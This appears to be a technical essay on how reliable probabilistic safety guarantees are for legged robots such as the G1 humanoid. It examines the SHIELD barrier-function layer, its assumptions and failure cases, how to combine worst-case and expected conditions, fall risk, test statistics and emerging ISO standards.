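Someone who could see the whole robot would predict its gait sway, so the sway belongs in the average, but a fixed mean leaves it out. If the torso sways 3 cm to each side once every two footsteps, it moves sideways at 0.28 m/s in the middle of a sway and travels 2.7 cm within 0.1 s. When a person stands 21 cm to the robot's side, this unpredicted movement uses up about an eighth of h. At 4 cm, it uses up about two thirds.

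The choice of training data could cause a larger error. Yang and colleagues recorded the robot walking without obstacles, and they give the model the user's unfiltered command. They explain that using the filtered command would create an algebraic loop, because the filter needs the predicted residual to choose a command and the model would need that command to predict the residual.

Suppose the user holds the joystick at 0.5 m/s, and the layer has cut the command to 0.1 m/s because a pedestrian is close. The robot is walking at 0.1 m/s, as instructed. The autoencoder receives a command of 0.5 m/s and positions that show a speed of 0.1 m/s. In recordings without a filter, that combination occurs mainly when the robot has just started walking and is still speeding up, so the model may predict a residual of about −0.4 m/s. If the layer adds this residual to the safety condition, as the paper's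 text describes, it calculates that a command of 0.5 m/s will move the robot at 0.1 m/s, and it sends the 0.5 m/s command.

The algorithm as printed would not have this problem, because it leaves the mean residual out of the safety condition. Yang and colleagues do not report such a surge on the G1, and it is unclear which version they ran. Engineers could avoid the problem by giving the model the filtered commands from previous ticks, which the layer already has, and recording some data with the filter running.

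Cosner writes in his thesis that because the controllers use learned distributions instead of the true ones, the theoretical guarantees "do not necessarily hold". He leaves how to retain the guarantees to future work, and suggests studying how far the learned distribution can be from the true one.

### Two people at once

The proof of SHIELD's covariance correction covers only one obstacle, because with several the lowest barrier value is no longer concave.

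Suppose a robot stands between two people with 20 cm of clearance on each side, and its next footstep will sway it 5 cm towards one or the other with equal probability. The barrier value for either person is 0.952 now, so with α = 0.99 the average at the next footstep has to be at least 0.942. The layer checks only one person, calculates 0.947 after the covariance correction, and lets the robot stand there. But the robot ends up 15 cm from one of the two people whichever way it sways, so the lowest barrier value is always 0.72, and the true expected condition fails because this is well below 0.942.

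The layer can avoid this problem by treating each person separately, since the average barrier value for each one is 0.949, which passes. If the layer enforces the condition for every person nearby, Freedman's bound applies to each of them, and engineers can add the bounds, as Fushimi and colleagues did for four discs in simulation. Two people at 1% each give a bound of 2%. However, one command must then satisfy several conditions, and in a dense crowd there may be no command that does.

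### Ticks, scans and people who walk

Yang and colleagues consider safety only at sample times. This gap is the easiest to close. Even a falling robot moves only about 1.5 cm between samples, so adding 2 cm to its radius is enough.

The assumption of accurate perception is harder to meet, because the bound is calculated from the measured h. In the walking example, a 20% target at a clearance of 21 cm gives α = 0.978. If the pedestrian is 5 cm closer than the scanner measures, the same α gives a bound of about 39%.

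Some perception errors could be much larger than 5 cm. If two people stand shoulder to shoulder, SHIELD's clustering may merge them into one cylinder with a radius of 0.3 m, which would leave about 30 cm of each person outside it if it were midway between them. Cosner writes that exact state measurements and accurate perception models are rare in robotics, but SHIELD's theorem has no term for errors in either.

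The theorem also treats the pedestrian as stationary. The layer updates the obstacle positions as it runs but holds them fixed within each prediction. A pedestrian walking towards the robot at 1.4 m/s covers 14 cm in 0.1 s. If the clearance was 21 cm, this lowers h from 1 to 0.35 even if the robot stands still. The recordings contain no pedestrians, so neither the learned residual nor σ includes this motion.

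Cosner treats fast-moving obstacles in a separate part of the thesis, on a four-legged robot and a quadrotor. He finds that simple one-step filters quickly lead to safety failures there because they don't look ahead, so he puts the barrier condition into a planner that optimises over a longer horizon. On the quadrotor, a Kalman filter estimates the obstacle's path on the assumption that the obstacle flies like a thrown ball. That assumption works for a ball, but a pedestrian can stop or turn at any moment.

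### Targets that no α can meet

Even if all the assumptions hold, there may be no α that gives the chosen risk. The strictest setting is α = 1, which doesn't let the average of h fall at all. Take h = 0.2, a clearance of 4 cm, with δ = 0.5, σ = 0.1 and K = 10. The formula's two inputs are then

b = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and v = 0.01 × 10/0.25 = 0.4,

and the bound is

(0.4/0.8)^0.8 × e^0.4 = 0.574 × 1.492 ≈ 86%.

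The layer cannot meet any target below 86%. The table shows the lowest target it can meet at other distances, with σ = 0.1 and K = 10.

| Clearance | h | Lowest target with δ = 0.5 | Lowest target with δ = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cm | 0.2 | 86% | 90% |
| 10 cm | 0.5 | 47% | 63% |
| 21 cm | 1 | 10% | 28% |
| 45 cm | 2 | 0.14% | 3.8% |
| 71 cm | 3 | 0.0008% | 0.4% |

A 1% target is available only beyond about 34 cm with δ = 0.5, and beyond about 60 cm with δ = 1.6.

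The plot Yang and colleagues use to illustrate the choice of α doesn't show this. It assumes h = 10 and δ = 0.01. With the barrier function from their simulation, h gets close to 10 only very far from every obstacle, so the plot covers the easiest case.

When no α meets the target, setting α = 1 is a sensible fallback because, on average, the robot then stops approaching. However, the bound is still 86% at 4 cm.

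The true risk here is lower than 86% but not small. If shortfalls are roughly normal, the robot leaves the safe set within ten footsteps about 40% of the time. If h is usually 0.02 above its average and 0.5 below it once in 26 footsteps, the robot leaves 32% of the time. So 4 cm from the limit is too close for a robot whose clearance varies by 2 cm per footstep.

One-step filters tend to bring robots to the edge of the safe set. In one of Cosner's simulations, a point has to get around an obstacle to reach a goal, but under a one-step filter many of its paths get stuck on that edge. Cosner warns that a real robot stuck in such a position has little or no tolerance for disturbances. SHIELD also slows the G1 to a halt near the edge if a user steers it straight at a person, and the lowest available target there approaches 100%.

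### From a tenth of a second to an hour

In the simulation, a window is ten ticks of 0.01 s, so a 1% target covers only the next 0.1 s. The union bound adds 1% for each window and reaches 100% after 10 s. Each simulated trial lasted 20 s, so at this target the theorem gives no guarantee for a complete trial.

An hour has 36,000 such windows. To keep the sum below 1%, each window needs a target of

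0.01/36,000 ≈ 0.00000028,

or about 3 in 10 million. Such a low target pushes the robot further from people. With the simulation's δ = 1 and an assumed σ of 0.01 per tick (about 2 mm of movement), a 1% target needs at least 17 cm of clearance at the start of the window, and the one-hour target needs 51 cm. With δ = 0.1, which seems closer to what a G1 can do in one tick, the distances fall to 4 cm and 10 cm. A better δ would therefore do a lot for SHIELD on long runs, provided that the learned averages are accurate.

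The sum limits what the theorem can prove and doesn't predict a collision every ten seconds. SHIELD solves for the α at which the bound equals the target, so it assigns the full 1% to every window, even when nobody is near. For example, when the nearest person is 4.6 m away, with δ = 1 and σ = 0.01, the solution is α ≈ 0.79. Over ten ticks, this would allow the average of h to fall so far that the robot ended up 17 cm from the person, which would require it to cover 4.4 m in a tenth of a second. The robot can't move that fast, so the actual risk in that window is zero, but the window still adds 1% to the sum.

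Engineers could leave out windows that start too far from anyone for a collision. Even a falling robot and a person walking towards it get only about 30 cm closer in 0.1 s, so a window that starts with a larger gap can't end in a collision. This would help a lot on an empty pavement but very little in a crowd, where most windows start close to somebody.

### Violating steps and violated windows

The theorem limits the share of windows that contain a violation, but the simulation results give the share of steps in violation, which can be very different. If the robot spent 20 consecutive steps of each 2,000-step trial inside an obstacle's safety distance, the reported figure would be 1%, even though the robot would have left the safe set in all 100 trials.

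The reported share of violating steps is also an average over the whole run, and the robot may spend much of that run in open space. The theorem's bound is stronger because it applies wherever the window starts, even close to an obstacle. The bound doesn't cover windows that start with h negative, but the reported share includes all of their violating steps.

The same data could have been used to test the bound directly. The 100 trials contain 20,000 windows, enough to measure a 1% failure rate to within about 0.15 percentage points if the windows were independent. Grouping the windows by starting clearance would also show where the bound is loose and where it is tight.

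### What the target risk still means

The SHIELD paper concludes that the layer uses barrier functions "to guarantee safety in probability", but in the corresponding sentence of his thesis, Cosner writes that it uses them "to achieve risk-aware safety". He adds that the probability bound "is not well-calibrated for this scenario" and works best as a "tuning knob". Collisions were still far less frequent than the target, he reports.

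Engineers can use the target P to make the robot more or less cautious even if the estimates of δ and σ are inaccurate. For any fixed δ and σ, lowering P raises α whenever a solution exists, so the robot approaches people more slowly. The simulation confirmed this trade-off. Engineers can then measure the failure rate in tests for each P they choose.

The risk percentage depends on many more assumptions. A target of 1% means a 1% risk over the next K ticks if δ and σ are large enough, the learned average of h is not too high, and the only person nearby is standing still where the scanner detects them.

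## Choosing a guarantee for a legged robot in use

A company that wants a G1 to work near people has to keep it from walking into somebody, scraping along a wall, hitting itself with its arm, or falling over. No single guarantee suits all of these failures, because they differ in how much harm one violation does and in whether a bound on the residual leaves the robot any room to move.

### Matching the guarantee to the harm

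A worst-case condition is most justified for contact with a person. A collision hurts somebody who gains nothing from the extra clearance the robot kept on other steps, so averaging the harm against that clearance makes little sense. But a humanoid probably can't back away as fast as a pedestrian walks without risking a fall, so no condition on the robot's commands can rule out contact with somebody who walks into it.

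Engineers can still require a narrower worst-case guarantee, that the robot never closes the gap to a person by its own movement. If contact happens, the robot is then standing still or backing away. Roboticists call this passive safety. An expected condition is reasonable for the larger distance that the robot normally keeps from people, because coming 5 cm too close is a nuisance, and engineers mainly need to limit how often the robot comes too close and by how much.

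Scraping a wall mostly just damages paint, so an expected condition is enough there. In a corridor 1.2 m wide, a cautious worst-case bound left the robot with no allowed command, whereas an expected condition lets it through. Engineers can even base h on repair costs, which they couldn't do for hitting a person. This applies only to walls. A safety layer that uses position and heading represents the edge of a loading platform in much the same way as a wall, but the edge needs a worst-case condition because going over it even once is a disaster.

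A worst-case guarantee is easiest to require for self-collision, because engineers know the shape of every limb, only the robot moves its limbs, and the residual is the joints' tracking error. A centimetre of padding around each arm restricts the robot very little, except in tasks that bring the hands close together, such as holding a small box, where the padding may rule out the grasp. A limit on how hard the limbs press together would suit those tasks better.

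Falling is the hardest risk to guarantee against, because every other guarantee assumes that the robot responds to its commands, and a toppling robot does not. A condition on the expected stability margin is a poor fit, since wide margins on 99 footsteps don't make up for a fall on the next one. The natural requirement is that the robot stays standing under every push up to a stated force, such as the 50 N that Oh and colleagues used for their simulated quadruped. But their filter relies on neural networks that only approximate the worst case. For now, a buyer should also ask for a measured fall rate and add it to the other risks.

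A collision condition can even cause a fall. Morton and colleagues simulate a humanoid walking towards a bar at head height. It can avoid the bar by crouching forwards or bending backwards, but it is unstable when it bends backwards. A barrier condition covers only one step ahead, so it can't be used to predict which movement will lead to a fall. A remote operator can choose between the movements, but Morton and colleagues leave the fully autonomous case to future work.

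### A worst-case floor under an expected condition

The robot can use both conditions at once. The expected condition keeps it at a comfortable distance most of the time, and the worst-case condition is a backup that prevents contact.

As an example, let s be the gap between the robot's body and a pedestrian who is standing still, and suppose the comfortable distance is 20 cm. For the expected condition, h is zero at s = 20 cm and otherwise has the same form as in the walking example, with α = 0.9 per footstep. For the floor, engineers assume that no footstep brings the robot more than 11 cm closer than commanded. At three footsteps a second, an approach speed v covers v/3 metres per footstep, so the gap stays positive if

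s − v/3 − 0.11 ≥ 0, or v ≤ 3·(s − 0.11).

At 0.5 m/s, the floor needs a gap of 28 cm. Both conditions cap the approach speed, so the layer applies the lower cap.

Normally the floor has no effect because the expected condition is stricter. At a gap of 28 cm, the expected condition allows an approach of only about 0.02 m/s. The floor matters when the learned model is wrong. Suppose the model predicts that the robot will walk 0.4 m/s slower than commanded, which could happen with SHIELD if the user holds the joystick forward while the layer is braking. The expected condition then permits a command of 0.42 m/s, and if the robot follows it exactly, it approaches at 0.42 m/s.

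| Footsteps taken | Gap with the expected condition only | Gap with the floor as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 cm | 28 cm |
| 1 | 14 cm | 14 cm |
| 2 | 1 cm | 11 cm |
| 3 | Contact | 11 cm |

The floor works here because its 11 cm bound does not come from the learned model. If engineers took both the average and the bound from the same network, one error could invalidate both conditions. For the same reason, the floor should probably use the nearest raw point from the laser scanner rather than the fitted cylinder, because part of a person can fall outside the cylinder.

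Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, limits the effect of network errors in a related way. The network learns only a correction that is never negative, and the robot subtracts it from the measured distance to the obstacle. The predicted safe set therefore never overlaps an obstacle that the robot has detected, however wrong the correction is. This doesn't guarantee enough room to brake, because the correction may be too small. The tests used ground robots and drones.

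When no command satisfies both conditions, the layer should relax the expected one, which it can do with a slack variable, and leave the floor unchanged. The floor is easier to satisfy than most worst-case conditions because it has α = 0 and requires only that the robot avoid contact. A robot standing between two people can stay where it is as long as it has 11 cm on each side.

The 11 cm bound has to include whatever the robot does while braking. If the robot needs a second footstep to stop and covers up to 8 cm during that step, the bound becomes 19 cm and the gap needed at 0.5 m/s rises from 28 cm to 36 cm. Engineers should measure the bound during hard braking, when the residual is likely to be largest.

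### When stopping is not safe

On most wheeled robots, the last resort is to cut the power, which locks the wheels and keeps the robot where it is. A biped without power falls, and Michele Silva of the functional safety firm Reynolds & Moore says in Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* that "it can fall over and crush you".

A falling robot reaches the ground in about a second if it behaves like a weight on top of a 0.7 m rod that starts with a tilt of 5 degrees. A G1 is 1.32 m tall, so it can hit a person whose centre is up to about 1.6 m from its feet. SHIELD's safety distance is 0.68 m between centres. To avoid hitting anyone in a fall, the robot would have to keep a further 0.94 m away from everyone, and that is impossible on a busy pavement.

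An emergency stop for a humanoid needs at least two levels. A request to stop walking should leave the motors on so that the walking controller can keep the robot balanced. The power should be cut only if that fails, or once the robot has lowered itself. The German company Neura Robotics takes this approach with its 80 kg humanoid 4NE1, according to its founder, David Reger. If a knee joint stops responding, the robot tries to recover its balance, and if it can't, it collapses onto itself. Reger gives no test results, and the collapse depends on the remaining joints still working.

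A safety layer that edits velocity commands has little control over any of this. It can command zero velocity, but the network underneath has to keep the robot balanced. The layer doesn't control the arms either. A hand stretched out in front can reach beyond the 0.38 m disc that SHIELD uses for the robot's body, and the layer would still calculate a positive clearance.

Standing still can also leave the robot without a safe option. Morton and colleagues consider a humanoid at rest with an obstacle moving towards it. Their whole-body filter assumes that feet on the ground stay there, so it has no solution here, and the robot cannot avoid a collision without taking a step. They add a separate barrier condition on the robot's planar velocity, and when it becomes active, a planner generates footsteps that follow the safe velocity. They say this rule is safe in most cases but gives no firm guarantee.

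Engineers can estimate the risk from falls even without a proof about them. As an invented example, suppose a robot falls once in 100 hours, somebody is within its reach 10% of the time, and that person occupies a tenth of the directions in which it could fall. If these factors are independent, the robot falls on somebody about once in 10,000 hours. But if falls are ten times as frequent when the layer is braking for a person, and the robot always topples towards them, it falls on somebody about once in 100 hours. A fall rate measured while walking in an empty hall is therefore a poor guide to the risk near people.

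### Command, training or whole body

Recent designs differ in where they apply the safety condition. SHIELD applies it to the velocity command, where it can keep the robot's torso away from people and walls.

In *CBF-RL*, Yang and colleagues apply a control barrier function during training, through a filter and an added reward. The filter has only one linear condition, so a formula gives the safe velocity closest to the one the policy proposes, and training doesn't need a solver.

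The point robot trained with both the training filter and the reward reached its goal 92.7% of the time without a runtime filter. The rate was 91.9% with the reward alone and 51.4% with neither. The reward therefore seems to account for nearly all of the improvement, since a difference of 0.8 percentage points could easily be chance. The training filter helped more when Yang and colleagues added random velocity errors to the simulation, with a success rate of 91.7% with both and 87.6% with the reward alone.

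On the G1, the network controls the 12 leg joints. For stairs, the barrier function is the distance from the swinging foot to the next riser. The robot climbed stairs with 30 cm risers when trained with the barrier terms, but clipped its feet and stumbled when trained without them. Training is a good way to enforce this barrier, because a toe should never hit a riser on any staircase, and fewer trips should mean fewer falls. Yang and colleagues don't say how many times they ran the obstacle or stair tests.

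Their theorem covers much less than the experiments. It applies to a point that moves exactly at the filtered velocity, and shows that a filter designed for continuous time also works in a simulation with small time steps, apart from an error that vanishes as the steps shrink. It doesn't cover the trained network running without the filter. The point robot's failure rate of about 7% without the filter would be hard to accept for contact with people, but might be acceptable for scraping walls if a crew can repaint them.

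Morton and colleagues put conditions on the whole body and leave the network unchanged. One of their two filters acts on the reference motion and the other on the joint torques. They tested the filters in simulation on a motion that makes the robot hit itself and on a hand strike at a table, with 100 trials for each combination. The trials varied settings such as the table's height and played the motion at between half and twice its normal speed. The results table is for a motion-tracking network called TWIST2.

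| Filter | Self-collision: frames in violation | Self-collision: deepest violation | Table strike: frames in violation | Table strike: deepest violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6% | 97 mm | 20.6% | 424 mm |
| Reference motion only | 8.5% | 12 mm | 12.6% | 100 mm |
| Joint torques only | 0.35% | 0.5 mm | 0.28% | 0.09 mm |
| Both | 0.02% | 0.03 mm | 0.05% | 0.02 mm |

The depths are averages over the trials. A second network, SONIC, gave a similar pattern, though with the torque filter alone the hand was past the table's surface in 3.1% of frames, and its maximum depth averaged 6 mm. Violations this small make a worst-case requirement on self-collision realistic, because a few millimetres of extra padding would prevent nearly all of them.

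Morton and colleagues tested the torque filter only with both feet planted, so the results provide little evidence about a robot that strikes something while walking. On a real G1, the torque filter alone let the hand go slightly past the limit in fast movements, probably because the model of the robot wasn't exact. They conclude that a robot needs both filters.

Their optimisation includes a slack variable so that it always has a solution, motors have torque limits that the theory often ignores, and a filter that runs at 50 Hz can miss violations between updates. They write that these departures from the theory void any formal guarantee, but that barrier functions remain useful for "softer" notions of safety. That seems right, so the evidence for the method is its test results.

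A humanoid that works around people will probably need the condition in more than one place. Training can reduce trips, a layer on the velocity command can keep the torso at a distance, and a whole-body filter can cover the arms. These parts can interfere with each other. For example, the velocity layer must account for how far the arms reach, and Morton and colleagues warn that a torque filter can push the network into situations outside its training.

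### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a robot passes n people in n independent trials and never touches anyone. If the true collision probability per trial is p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is very close to 3. Showing a collision rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 clean trials. At five minutes each, that is 25 hours of testing. A single collision raises the requirement to about 470 trials.

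The same rule applies to results with no observed failures. Morton and colleagues recorded no self-collisions in 100 trials with both filters and the SONIC network, which is compatible with a self-collision rate of up to 3% for that motion.

A rate of 1% per encounter is also far too high for most uses. A robot that passes 200 people a day would hit two a day at that rate. To show that it hits fewer than one person a year, it would need about 219,000 encounters without a hit, or three years of work. A fleet of 100 robots could collect them in 11 days, but only if the robots work in the conditions the claim covers.

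The trials also have to be independent and run under the same conditions. Three hundred passes by the same two colleagues in the same hallway are closer to a few independent trials than to three hundred. If the company retrains the walking network halfway through, the count should start again, because the earlier trials tested a different network.

Tests can't establish a worst-case guarantee, because no number of clean trials shows that a failure is impossible. But engineers can test the assumptions behind the proof, which is easier than testing the outcome. In the floor example, they need to check that no footstep brings the robot more than 11 cm closer than commanded. They can do this with virtual pedestrians that exist only in the safety layer, so the robot brakes and turns as it would near people without putting anyone at risk. An hour of walking gives 10,800 footsteps. If none exceeds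 the bound and the footsteps are independent, the rate of exceeding it is below about 0.03% per footstep.

Recorded residuals also give more information than a collision count. If the largest is 4 cm, the 11 cm bound leaves ample room, and if several are close to 10 cm, engineers have a warning before a failure. Engineers can use the same recordings to compute a conformal margin, which is a bound for a stated failure rate.

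### Safety standards for robots that balance

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. The standard covers robots on legs or wheels that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". A committee was reviewing the draft in June 2026. DIN, the German standards body, lists a matching European project that began in January 2026.

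The proposal for ISO's project *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* explains why existing standards are not enough. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes balancing robots. ISO 10218, for industrial robots, doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around. ISO 13482 doesn't cover robots in industrial environments.

The new standard applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it won't cover a G1 on a pavement. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, such as a humanoid steered by joystick. Adding a safety layer that overrides the joystick arguably brings the robot back under the standard, because the operator no longer has sole control.

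ISO published the new edition of ISO 10218-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, on 5 February 2025. It sets requirements for inherently safe design, risk reduction measures and information for use, and treats the robot as an incomplete machine. Part 2 sets the requirements for a complete installation. ISO 25785-1 likewise covers only the robot, and a planned second part will cover the robot's applications.

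The published scopes describe the hazards a manufacturer must address, but not how much evidence is enough. ISO 25785-1 is to cover all significant hazards when people use the robot as intended or misuse it in specified ways that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee. Its scope gives no acceptable failure rate or number of trials, and it doesn't mention expected or worst-case conditions. Its wording still fits a worst-case guarantee fairly well, because a disturbance set also states the conditions under which the robot should be safe.

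The closest standard for robots used among the public is ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, which will replace the 2014 edition of ISO 13482. Its final draft was in the approval phase in June 2026. The draft bases its requirements on the conditions for physical contact between people and robots, which suggests that some contact can be acceptable. A manufacturer following this approach would need to show how hard its robot can hit somebody as well as how often, and a barrier function based only on distance does not measure force or speed.
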